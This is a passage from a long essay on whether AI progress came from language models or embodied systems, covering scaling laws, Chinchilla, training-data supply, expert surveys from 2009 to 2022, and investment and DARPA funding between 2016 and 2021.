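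A similar formula relates loss to computing power, with an exponent of only 0.05, so halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much computing power. Like Bisk and colleagues, who had worked from LAMBADA scores, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that returns diminish as scale increases. With the scaling laws, however, a laboratory could estimate beforehand how much its spending would reduce the loss.

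OpenAI tested the trend with GPT-3, training eight models of different sizes and extending the trend by a factor of a hundred in computing power. The loss stayed very close to the predicted line. This is strong evidence against a sudden plateau in 2020, but it is still an extrapolation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local fits whose slope can change from one regime to another, not as theorems.

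The formula also predicts only the loss, not whether a model with a loss of 1.62 will be able to do arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would keep leading to better results on useful tasks. They suggested that smooth progress in loss might hide sudden-looking changes in ability, much as steady economic growth reveals little about which inventions lie behind it. The people who decided to build GPT-3 could calculate its loss fairly well, but they had to guess what it would be able to do.

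### What Chinchilla corrected

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended that a laboratory with ten times as much computing power train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. OpenAI roughly followed this advice with GPT-3, which it trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter.

The advice was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that a model's size and the amount of text it trains on should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computing power, a model should be about 3.2 times larger and train on about 3.2 times as much text. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same computing power as DeepMind's Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) and four times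 as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb.

Their formula has three parts:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data were, and A and B are constants. The second term is the loss added when the model is too small, and the third is the loss added when there is too little training text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives about 0.35 for both exponents, so ten times as much text removes about 55% of the third term and none of the other two. When the second or third term is much larger than the other, it is more useful to reduce the larger one. Other groups have since confirmed that model size and training text should grow together,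 according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), although the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the text is better.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a problem in their original scaling laws. Their recommended amount of text grew too slowly for the largest models, so two of their formulas would eventually contradict each other. They estimated this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text. Two years later, Chinchilla was trained on more than a trillion tokens and performed better as a result.

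The correction helps the case for text more than it hurts it. All the GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens, so the 2.7-billion-parameter version had 111 tokens per parameter, the 13-billion version had 23, and the 175-billion version had 1.7. At least some of the slowdown on LAMBADA between the 13-billion and 175-billion models may therefore have come from too little training text, rather than from a limit on what models can learn from text. The sceptics of 2020 were judging models that could have been considerably better for the same money.

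### Text that people had already written

GPT-3's largest source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. OpenAI took 41 monthly collections from 2016 to 2019, discarded most of the text as low-quality or duplicated, and kept about 410 billion tokens. At the 1.4 tokens per word that Kaplan and colleagues measured on web text, that is nearly 300 billion words. A person typing forty words a minute, full time, would need about 60,000 years to type them. OpenAI didn't have to pay anyone to write the text, because people had already written it for their own reasons. Hassabis used to ask how much someone would know after reading all of Wikipedia. GPT-3 was trained on the whole English Wikipedia more than three times over, and that was only 3% of its training.

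Someone has to collect every hour of a robot's training data. Asked what he would do if he ran a robotics company, Zaremba said he would hire many people to operate robots in parallel, record a million attempts at some task, and train a model on them. If each attempt took a minute, the recordings would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of work for one operator. A company can afford that, but the data would cover only a few kinds of movement.

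Simulation gave the robot team as much practice as it could pay to compute, and the resulting 13,000 years is a lot of data. But all of that practice was with one cube in one hand, and it was only roughly realistic. Akkaya and colleagues wrote that they had no way to capture the cube accurately in simulation. Text is much more varied because millions of people with different concerns wrote it.

A single word also carries a lot of information in very few bits, as Zaremba pointed out. A token from the vocabulary of about 50,000 that Kaplan and colleagues used fits in 16 bits, while one uncompressed colour image of 300 by 300 pixels takes about 2.2 million. Most of those bits don't help decide where to put a finger, but a network has to process them to pick out the ones that do.

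Free data is the best explanation of why language models pulled ahead when they did. This explanation does not depend on any theory of meaning, so even someone who fully accepted the octopus argument could have predicted that the field with free data would move first. But it explains only the timing. Robots useful enough to sell would collect data as they worked, and Zaremba mentioned this kind of feedback as the second stage of a robotics business.

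The supply of text is also finite, and Chinchilla's finding that models should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter means it will run out sooner. If the internet holds fourteen trillion words, as Hassabis estimated, that is about 20 trillion tokens. This is enough to train a model of about a trillion parameters, less than six times the size of GPT-3. Developers can go further by reusing text, choosing it better or adding images, but they can't keep increasing the amount of text tenfold. On this reading, there was a sound argument for the plateau claim that its supporters in 2020 did not use.

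### Who expected text to go far

Some people did expect scaling to work, though it is easy to exaggerate in hindsight how sure they were and what they claimed. The firmest statements from the time are in OpenAI's own papers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, co-written by Dario Amodei, then a research leader there, said that its results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which Amodei and Sutskever co-wrote with others in May 2020, defended scaling but also warned about the limits of pure prediction. In public, then, the two best-known advocates predicted that the next few increases in scale would bring improvements, but did not say that text alone would be enough.

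Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, went further in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay published online in 2020 soon after the GPT-3 paper. Branwen argued that simple networks trained with enough data and computing power would keep developing more general abilities, because those abilities are the easiest way to predict the data well. Branwen's main evidence was GPT-3's ability to learn from examples. Branwen also thought DeepMind expected to have to find the right algorithms piece by piece, and that few organisations besides OpenAI believed in scale. DeepMind published its language model Gopher nineteen months after the GPT-3 paper, which fits that description. Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" had argued in 2019 for methods that exploit computing power, but it did not single out text.

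Other evidence comes from recollections, which deserve less weight because the people giving them already knew the bet was going well. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that he had noticed the pattern years earlier in work on speech recognition, where larger networks and more data kept helping. He also credited Sutskever with telling him early on that the models "just want to learn". Zaremba said in 2021 that the scaling research had started as safety work, when people at OpenAI tried to estimate what resources general AI would take. These accounts are plausible and fit the papers.

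Sutskever was less confident in an earlier private email, which OpenAI later published. He wrote to Musk in February 2016 that solving "concepts" would not be enough to get AI, because other problems would remain. By early 2020, half of OpenAI's staff bet that human-like AI would arrive within fifteen years, according to *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020), though this optimism is little evidence of their view of text.

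The advocates were mistaken about how to divide computing power between model size and training text, and Branwen, who relied on the same curves, made the same mistake. The advocates' only good evidence that a lower loss would lead to useful abilities was that it had done so from GPT-1 to GPT-3. Their advantage over the sceptics was a measured trend, which held when they spent a large sum to test it.

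## What expert surveys from 2012 to 2022 show

Position papers and laboratory records show what a few dozen prominent people expected around 2020. Surveys are the best evidence of how many other researchers agreed, and they show only partial support for the expectation that embodiment would drive progress. Nobody who surveyed AI experts between 2012 and 2022 seems to have asked directly whether the next advances would come from embodied agents or from language. Survey designers mostly asked when AI would reach particular milestones, and occasionally asked about methods.

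*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes an earlier survey that had the closest thing to a direct question about embodiment. The respondents were 21 people at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, one question was whether the first such systems would have a physical body, a virtual one or only a minimal one. A few participants were very optimistic about robotics as the route to general AI, and the rest thought it probably unnecessary. One suggested that a machine might pass a third-grade exam through advances in language processing without being as intelligent as a third-grader.

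The survey had only 21 respondents, and AI Impacts warns that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about general AI. But most of the respondents did AI research and had thought about how to build a general system, and few thought it would need a robot.

### Methods that experts thought would help

Müller and Bostrom surveyed a larger group in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people, and 170 (31%) replied. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that matches or beats an ordinary person in most professions. Respondents could choose any number of 17 options. These are the seven most popular, along with two others that matter here.

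| Research approach | Share of respondents who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |

About a third of the respondents thought embodiment would help, but the average respondent ticked nearly five options, so a single tick did not mean much. Language was not on the list. Someone who foresaw today's language models in 2012 could have ticked neural networks, hardware and datasets, each of which got slightly more ticks than embodied systems, though datasets led by only one.

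Only seven people ticked robotics, which is odd because a robot is the most obvious embodied system. Respondents may have had simulated bodies in mind, or they may have seen robotics as a use of general AI and not a way to produce it, but we can't tell which from their answers.

Müller and Bostrom attached little significance to the options they listed, which came from many sources. They included the question partly to get people thinking before they gave dates. They also wondered whether people who considered embodied systems crucial would expect a longer wait for high-level machine intelligence, and found no relevant link. One would expect a link if these people thought both that a machine needs a body and that bodies are hard to build.

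The sample was also unusual. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on general AI that Müller and Bostrom hosted or organised, and only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had long argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. The survey may therefore have missed some of the people most sympathetic to embodiment, although Dreyfus was so sceptical of AI that he might not have chosen any of the methods listed.

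### Tasks with and without a body

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 1,634 researchers were contacted and 352 (21%) responded. The questions included when each of 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

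Between 24 and 52 randomly chosen respondents judged each task. Some gave the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. If one person's curve is at 30% after eight years and another's is at 70%, the average is 50%, so the joint forecast for a 50% chance is eight years.

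Only three of the 32 tasks need a robot, and the table below includes all three. The six language tasks are the ones that an educated adult could do and that require a system to take in and produce ordinary language. The last two rows are mathematical tasks, which need no body and little conversation.

| Task | People asked | Median forecast, in years from 2016 | Forecast date | State in late 2026 |
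|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | | | | |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 30 | 5.6 | 2022 | Not met. Robots fold clothes, but not at that speed and reliability |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | 35 | 8.4 | 2025 | Not met |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 28 | 11.8 | 2028 | Not due until 2028 |
| **Language** | | | | |
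| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 42 | 8 | 2024 | Met for most widely spoken languages |
| Provide phone banking as well as human operators | 31 | 8.2 | 2025 | Unclear. Voice systems take calls, but customers may find them more annoying |
| Answer simple factual questions using the internet | 46 | 7.2 | 2024 | Broadly met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions using the internet | 38 | 9.8 | 2026 | Met |
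| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 47 | 10 | 2026 | Met |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 42 | 9.6 | 2026 | Met |
| **Mathematical** | | | | |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition for undergraduates | 45 | 33.8 | 2050 | Met |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which theorems to prove | 31 | 43.4 | 2060 | Largely met, though people usually choose the problem |

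The physical tasks average 8.6 years and the language tasks 8.8, which suggests that machine-learning researchers in 2016 expected the two to advance at about the same rate.

Two language tasks make a poor comparison with folding laundry, because most adults can fold laundry but very few people can write a *New York Times* bestseller or translate a newly discovered language from a single parallel text. Respondents thought machines would take 33 years to write the bestseller and 16.6 years to do the translation. Including these tasks would raise the language average to 12.8 years and make it look as if experts expected robots to succeed first.

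The result also depends on how one combines the answers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reanalysed the 2016 data with a method that gives less weight to extreme answers. The forecasts for laundry, translation and the school essay stay close together, at 2024 or 2025, but the LEGO forecast moves from 2025 to 2035, so robots look slower than language. Neither method suggests that experts expected physical tasks to come first.

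### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

The last column of the table is mostly a judgement based on what leading systems can do. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues did not know of anyone who had tested recent language models on these tasks as worded, but they thought some of the tasks might already be feasible.

The experts predicted progress on language well. Five of the six language tasks were within reach by about the date they gave, and most of them earlier. The experts were too optimistic about tasks that require hands. Laundry, which they expected to be the easiest of the three physical tasks, is now more than four years overdue. The date they gave for running is still more than a year away.

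The largest errors were in mathematics, where the experts expected to wait until the middle of the century. In July 2026, two companies' systems scored full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, AFP reported in "AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest". In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in the theory of computation, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in "The Mathocalypse". The forecasts were wrong by more than two decades for the Olympiad and more than three for the proof.

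Respondents therefore expected a machine to fold shirts about 28 years before one could compete with the best undergraduates at mathematics, the reverse of what Moravec's paradox would suggest.

Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues took a similar view of whole occupations, giving machines an even chance of being able to drive a truck by 2027, work in a shop by 2031 and perform surgery by 2053. Those who had studied in North America expected surgery to be automated in 41 years and AI research in about 124. Those who had studied in Asia and Europe also expected surgeons to be replaceable decades before AI researchers. These answers also reflect factors other than the difference between physical and mental work, since people tend to think their own work is hard, and a machine that could do all AI research might soon be able to do most other things. But they do suggest that many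 researchers expected machines to take over much physical work before the most demanding intellectual work.

This comes close to the premise that experts expected embodiment to drive progress, but forecasts like these concern which abilities machines will have, while the premise concerns how machines will acquire them. Someone could expect robots to fold laundry by 2022 because engineers would program them well, without thinking that work on robots would advance the rest of AI. Bisk and colleagues thought that experience of the world would improve machines' language, so fast progress on translation would have been consistent with their view if the translator had been an embodied agent. A list of tasks and dates therefore can't show which of these views an expert held.

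### What had changed by 2019

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in September and October 2019, with some answers collected in March 2020 because of a technical error. The survey took place after GPT-2 and just before GPT-3, so it is the best evidence of what machine-learning researchers believed when the sceptics were writing their position papers. The team contacted 2,652 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Of these, 524 (20%) replied and 296 gave usable forecasts.

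| Task | Even chance by, 2016 survey | Even chance by, 2019 survey | Change in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 2024.1 | 2026.2 | None |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2035.3 | 2028.4 | Specialised robot hardware allowed in 2019 |
| Assemble an IKEA chair faster than the median person | Not asked | 2028.9 | |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024.4 | 2025.5 | None |
| Provide phone banking | 2022.4 | 2025.9 | None |
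| Write a history essay | 2025.3 | 2026.9 | High-school essay became a ten-page college essay |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2058.8 | 2034.1 | Must reach the list, not just be good enough |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2059.9 | 2030.6 | None |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2056.0 | 2044.1 | None |

The 2016 survey asked when each task would become feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would achieve it and make the result public. A task cannot be publicly achieved before it is feasible, so the new wording may explain why some forecasts moved later, such as those for laundry and translation. Forecasts that moved earlier, such as the one for the bestseller, must reflect a change in opinion unless the task itself had become easier. The LEGO task had become easier, because the 2019 survey no longer required a robot without specialised hardware.

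The bestseller forecast moved almost 25 years earlier, and Zhang and colleagues thought recent language models such as BERT might be the reason. This suggests that machine-learning researchers were already becoming more optimistic about language before GPT-3, but the evidence is thin. Only 27 people answered the question in 2016 and 35 in 2019, and the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance on one test (p = 0.055). With the 2016 study's averaging method, the forecast moved by 15 years instead of 25. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance of an AI bestseller within ten years rose from 1% to 20%, so most of them still thought it unlikely. The only person who answered the question in both surveys moved the date later, from 2066 to 2086.

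Respondents had become more optimistic about tasks that demand creativity or abstract thought, as well as about language. The Putnam forecast moved 29 years earlier, the largest shift, and the forecast for publishable theorems moved 12 years earlier. Language models may have been only part of the reason for the change.

In the 2019 survey, forecasts for the three physical tasks in the table averaged late 2027, while those for translation, phone banking and the essay averaged early 2026. Researchers therefore expected the language tasks slightly sooner, by less than two years, though a typical forecast came from about 36 people. This is little support for the claim that they expected robotics to advance first, and it does not show that they expected language to advance much faster than everything else.

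Respondents also predicted near-term progress poorly. In late 2019 they gave an even chance that a program would beat professional testers at all the classic Atari video games by 2024, while the earlier respondents had said 2033. DeepMind announced in March 2020 that it had done so. Both groups expected a program to beat the best human players at Angry Birds sooner than it would master any other task they were asked about, but none had done it by mid-2022. Players of Angry Birds knock down towers of blocks with a catapult, so a program has to judge how objects fall. The experts were too pessimistic about Atari and too optimistic about Angry Birds, even though both are simulated environments in the sense that mattered to DeepMind.

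### What language researchers thought in 2022

Specialists in language technology had the most direct reason to have a view on whether text would be enough. Julian Michael, who had written the long account of the octopus debate, led a survey of them in May and June 2022, two years after GPT-3 and about six months before ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports on 327 respondents, about 5% of the researchers who had co-written at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years. The team recruited partly through Twitter and personal networks, and Americans were overrepresented, at 58% of respondents compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association.

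Respondents agreed or disagreed with short statements. One was that scaling up existing techniques, with the data and computing power that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in language technology. A large majority disagreed. Respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree, and their guesses were far too high.

That gap affects how to read the arguments of 2020. People who doubted scaling often wrote as though most of their field disagreed with them. If opinion was similar two years earlier, most of the field shared their doubts. Michael and colleagues warn that such misjudgements lead people to spend effort defending a view as provocative when most of their colleagues already hold it.

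But the statement was extreme. Someone could reject it because they thought scaling would not solve a few problems, and still expect larger language models to make the fastest progress in AI. In the same survey, narrow majorities agreed that recent work on large-scale models was a significant step towards general AI, and that language researchers should take general AI seriously. The survey therefore shows that few specialists thought scale would be sufficient, but it is weaker evidence that they expected a plateau.

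Language researchers who doubted scale did not turn to robots either. Respondents split almost evenly on whether some important problems would require representations from linguistic theory, such as grammatical structures, and on whether they would require strong assumptions built in by experts. A large majority wanted the field to take more from neighbouring subjects; the question's examples were sociolinguistics, cognitive science and human-computer interaction. More respondents expected the most influential advances of the next ten years to come from the design of new problems and tasks than from any other option. Respondents had predicted that their colleagues would choose hardware and data.

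The near-even split over meaning in text-only models is the closest measure in these surveys of support for Bender and Koller's conclusion among the people they were addressing. A separate question asked about models that also learn from images or from "sensor and actuator data". It doesn't isolate embodiment, because a respondent who thought images were enough would have given the same answer as one who thought a machine needs a body.

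### A robot in the definition of general AI

Forecasting sites also show what people expected, because each question has to specify what would count as success. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* opened on 23 August 2020, three months after the GPT-3 paper. One of its conditions for success is that the system can assemble something with a robot.

That condition shows that the people who wrote and accepted this question in 2020 thought a general AI should be able to work with its hands. It isn't evidence that working with its hands would make an AI general, since a system that learned everything from text and images and then controlled a robot arm could pass. The condition also affected the forecasts, because anyone who expected chatbots to improve quickly and robots slowly had to give a date that depended mainly on robots. In February 2025, the median forecast from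 1,499 forecasters was April 2030, with a 25% probability of a date after April 2038.

Unlike the academic surveys, Metaculus tracks its forecasters' accuracy. But those forecasters choose to take part and need not know much about AI, so their median reflects informed public opinion more than the field's views.

### How many experts held the expectation

If any group commonly expected embodiment to drive AI progress, it should have been roboticists. For *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) surveyed 101 roboticists and 200 other AI researchers in early 2017. The median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2065 among the roboticists and 2061 among the others. Out of 70 occupations, the roboticists thought machines were likely to threaten 29 within two decades, and the other researchers 31. These differences are too small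 to mean much, but if anything the roboticists were slightly more cautious, which is not what one would expect if they thought their own field was about to lead. However, Walsh did not ask what would produce HLMI, and a roboticist who thought it required a body, and that embodiment was a hard problem, might also have given a late date.

The surveys partly support the premise. A third of the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed thought embodied systems would be among the main contributors to human-level AI, so this was a respectable view in 2013 but not the leading one. Machine-learning researchers in 2016 and 2019 expected robots and language systems to improve at about the same pace. In 2022 most language researchers doubted that scale would solve everything, but they mostly thought the missing pieces would come from linguistics and better-designed tasks. The one mistaken belief that most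 experts clearly shared was that AI would take decades longer than it did to do the hardest intellectual work.

The only large survey to include embodied systems in a list of methods dates from 2012 and 2013, before most of the simulated homes and playrooms existed and before computers beat the best Go players. Support for embodiment may have grown a good deal between then and 2020, as research on simulated agents did, but no large survey seems to have measured it.

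## Where the money went between 2016 and 2021

Investors put far more money into self-driving cars than into language technology in these years, but most of them were paying for a product, not backing a theory of intelligence. Their spending therefore doesn't show that they shared the outlook of the position papers. Funders who cared how machines would come to understand the world spent much less and divided their money between approaches.

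### Startups

Stanford University's AI Index regularly reports total private investment in AI companies by category. The table combines data from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022*. There was no 2020 edition.

| Edition | Period | Self-driving vehicles | Language technology | Robots |
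|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | January 2018 to October 2019 | $7.7 billion (1st) | No category above $3.1 billion | No category above $3.1 billion |
| 2021 | 2020 | $4.5 billion (2nd) | Speech, dialogue and translation, below $4.1 billion (5th) | Not among the ten largest |
| 2022 | 2021 | $8.1 billion (4th) | Language and customer support, $4.0 billion (9th) | No category; drones got $2.5 billion |
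| 2022 | 2017 to 2021 | $18.6 billion (6th) | $8.5 billion (9th) | No category |

The main text of the 2019 edition presents the $7.7 billion as one year's investment, but a note under the chart gives the period as 22 months. The note must be right, because the $7.7 billion is 9.9% of the total, which puts the total at about $78 billion. The Index counted $40.4 billion for 2018 and $37.4 billion for 2019 up to early November, which together match that total. Vehicles therefore received about $4.2 billion a year, much the same as in 2020.

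The editions do not form a continuous series because their funding minimums and categories changed. The first two counted companies that had raised more than $400,000, while the 2022 edition set the minimum at $1.5 million. The first three vehicle figures in the table add up to $20.3 billion, more than the $18.6 billion that the 2022 edition reports for a longer period. Rankings within one edition are more reliable than trends across editions.

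Robots are hard to find in these figures. The 2019 edition lists "robot process automation" as the fastest-growing category, but that is office software that copies data between forms. "Industrial automation" is grouped with oil and gas in one edition and with networks in another. The two "robotics/autonomous driving" companies among the largest investments of 2021 were Horizon Robotics, which mainly makes chips for cars, and Oxbotica, which makes driving software.

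Language technology looks stronger in a count of companies than in total funding. Between July 2018 and July 2019, text analytics made up 4.2% of the 4,403 AI companies that received funding worldwide and was among the five most common categories. In the United States, text analytics and chatbots together made up 8.6% of funded AI companies, and vehicles were not in the top five. Many investors were therefore willing to back language companies, but with smaller sums. Employers sought language-processing and robotics skills about equally, in 0.12% and 0.11% of American job advertisements in October 2019.

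### Why a bet on cars was not a bet on embodiment

A self-driving car is an embodied system because it perceives and acts in the physical world, but its backers wanted to sell rides, deliveries or vehicles. Someone who thought that learning from text was the best route to general intelligence could still have invested in cars, because driving is valuable even if it teaches a machine nothing else. In 2020, drug discovery received $13.8 billion, three times as much as cars, and nobody takes this as a prediction that work on chemistry would lead to general intelligence.

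Self-driving cars also cost more to develop than chatbots. A car company had to pay for vehicles, sensors and safety drivers before it had anything to sell, while a chatbot company in 2019 could manage with programmers and rented computers. Investors equally confident in both would have spent more on cars, so comparing dollars exaggerates their confidence in cars.

The Index also counts only money that investors put into companies. It leaves out what Google and Facebook spent on their own research, although labs like theirs made many of the decisions about which approach to pursue.

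### What DARPA paid for

Funding from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is better evidence because the agency explains why it funds research. Its Machine Common Sense programme was part of a $2 billion campaign called AI Next, according to Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018). Dave Gunning, the programme's first manager, called common sense "one of the biggest barriers" between narrow AI and more general AI.

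DARPA's 2018 call for proposals, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)*, set out two strategies. One was to build a system that learns from experience, like a child, and by the end of the programme knows what an 18-month-old knows about objects, places and other agents. The other was to build one that learns by reading the web, "like a research librarian", and can answer questions about everyday life.

The tests for the first strategy came from psychology. Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them, such as an object that seems to pass through a wall. Researchers would show a model similar videos and simulated scenes, and compare the measure of surprise it output with the infants' reactions. Harder tests would require the model to learn about a new object and then solve a problem. By the fourth year, DARPA wanted models to match infants on 80% of the tests of expectation and 50% of the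 tests of problem solving. Because teams could use any method and build in as much knowledge as they liked, the first strategy relied more on child psychology than on embodiment.

For the reading strategy, DARPA wanted 50% correct answers in the first year on each of five sets of questions, rising to 80% in the fourth. One set was PIQA, where each question has two possible answers, so a system could reach the first-year target by guessing. DARPA planned to start in June 2019, so the fourth year would end in mid-2023. GPT-3, a text-only model from outside the programme, passed the final target on PIQA in May 2020, about three years early. The programme's planners had expected reading to work, but more slowly than it did.

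Machine Common Sense had a modest budget. DARPA's *Defense Research Sciences*, a budget document from March 2019, lists $13.5 million for the programme in the 2019 fiscal year and $16.8 million planned for 2020, but does not divide the money between the two strategies. The 2019 AI Index puts DARPA's total planned spending on AI in 2020 at $506 million, so the programme's share was about 3%. DARPA planned to spend slightly more, $17.2 million, on protecting AI systems from deceptive data.

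The same document describes an older programme, Communicating with Computers, which aimed to link language to a machine's perception of the physical world. DARPA budgeted $41.6 million for it over fiscal years 2018 to 2020. One of its test tasks used blocks, but others involved organising biological knowledge and composing something with a person, so only part of this money went to grounding language this way.

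Most of the results DARPA publicised from the childlike strategy came from robots. DARPA (2022) reported that robots trained only in simulation had become better at skills such as grasping objects and adjusting their gait. In one experiment, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley taught a four-legged robot to adapt to different terrain, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA adding common sense to battlefield robots* (2022). Howard Shrobe, who managed the programme by then, hoped to give robots the common sense everyone has and then have them "simply read the instructions". He thus expected robots to gain experience first and read second, while many robot makers now work in the opposite order.

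Progress on infant-like reasoning was slower. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) found that recent deep-learning models could not predict what an agent would do from its goals and preferences, which infants can do by their first birthday. A year later, the programme's own evaluation team still began a paper by stating that AI systems "do not exhibit human-like common sense" (Moore, Oakes and colleagues, 2022).

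### A million dollars for learning like a child

In 2019 DARPA started a smaller programme, Grounded Artificial Intelligence Language Acquisition (GAILA), that came closer to the meaning claim. In its programme description, *GAILA*, DARPA blamed the weaknesses of language technology on its reliance on statistics, "with no regard for its meaning". It wanted a system that learns English by matching words to what it sees, as children do. According to Defense One's *DARPA wants AI to learn like a child* (2019), a system that had seen a black table, a white table and a black chair, for example, should be able to describe a white chair. Hermann and colleagues had already tested DeepMind's simulated agent on new combinations of this kind in 2017.

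The award was worth $1 million, half for each of two phases, Jordan Smith reported for the news site MeriTalk. That was probably the most each team could receive. Brown University won a grant to study how virtual agents with simulated bodies could learn words. GE and Siena College won another to build an agent that would learn language as if in a classroom (GE, 2019).

DARPA has published little about the results. Its September 2022 announcement of a successor, *Today's Analysts Require More from Machines*, says only that researchers developed technologies that mirrored a child's approach to learning. The successor was a four-year programme to help analysts interpret images and video, so DARPA kept the idea of grounding but did not require a body. About ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, DARPA wrote in the same announcement that current machine learning could not produce agents that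 converse with people except in limited, specially designed applications.

The agency therefore already believed some of what Bender and Koller would argue in 2020, and it still doubted language models after GPT-3. But it spent very little on research based on that belief compared with its other AI research, and its larger common-sense programme also funded a system that read the web.

### What the research community put first

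In August 2019 the Computing Community Consortium and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*. Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman led the work, which drew on workshops with many researchers. If the field had broadly expected embodiment to drive AI progress, the roadmap would probably have reflected that.

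The roadmap's first research priority was "integrated intelligence", meaning ways to combine separate AI skills, shared stores of knowledge about the world, and the study of human intelligence. The second was meaningful interaction with people, and the third was "self-aware learning", which included learning from small amounts of data and recognizing when an answer is uncertain. Learning to sense and act in real time was one item under the third, and training larger language models was not a priority either. Similarly, the language researchers surveyed in 2022 doubted that scale would be enough but did not turn to robots.

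The community working on embodied agents was nevertheless growing. ViGIL (2019), a December workshop on grounded language, invited people from machine learning, neuroscience and philosophy to debate why grounding "may (or may not) be important" for understanding language. The organisers left the question open, even though people who attend such a workshop are likely to favour grounding. The first Embodied AI workshop took place in June 2020 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and centred on three competitions in which agents had to find their way around buildings. By 2022 it had thirteen, some of which involved rearranging objects or following spoken-style instructions.

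Two of the first three competitions used software from Facebook and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. The Allen Institute released AI2-THOR, a set of simulated rooms, in 2017, and Facebook released Habitat, a fast simulator, in 2019. In 2020 the Allen Institute added simulated apartments with physical replicas, so researchers could check whether a program trained in the simulation also worked on a robot. Both organisations gave the tools away, which made the field much cheaper to join. A doctoral student with one graphics processor could work on household robots without owning a robot.

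The number of people training for such work grew more slowly than the number training in machine learning. In North America, the number of new computer science PhDs specialising in robotics or vision grew by 51% between 2010 and 2020, while the number specialising in AI or machine learning grew by 72%, according to Stanford HAI. These graduates had chosen their subjects several years earlier, and much work in vision has nothing to do with robots.

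### Google's robots and Microsoft's billion

Alphabet, Google's parent, came closest to betting on useful robots that learn. In November 2019 its laboratory for speculative projects introduced Everyday Robots, wheeled machines with one arm that learned to sort office rubbish. Two years later more than a hundred of them were working in Google's offices, where some wiped tables. Alphabet closed the project in early 2023, while it was cutting about 12,000 jobs, and moved some of the staff to Google's research division. The closure is weak evidence about the approach, since Alphabet was cutting costs in many places, but it does show that the company was less willing to keep paying for robots than for language models, which it was then rushing into its products. OpenAI had closed its robotics team in 2020 for reasons tied more directly to the rate of progress.

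Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, announced in July 2019, is the obvious example of money on the language side, and was about 33 times what DARPA budgeted for the first two years of its Machine Common Sense programme. The deal is good evidence that Microsoft expected scale to matter, but not that it had chosen text over action. Microsoft was buying a share in a laboratory that needed a great deal of computing power whichever approach won, and OpenAI agreed to buy that computing power from Microsoft. The investment looks like a bet on language models in hindsight, since GPT-2 had come out five months earlier, but OpenAI was then also training its robot hand and had recently built its Dota 2 agents.

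### Robots and world models in 2025 and 2026

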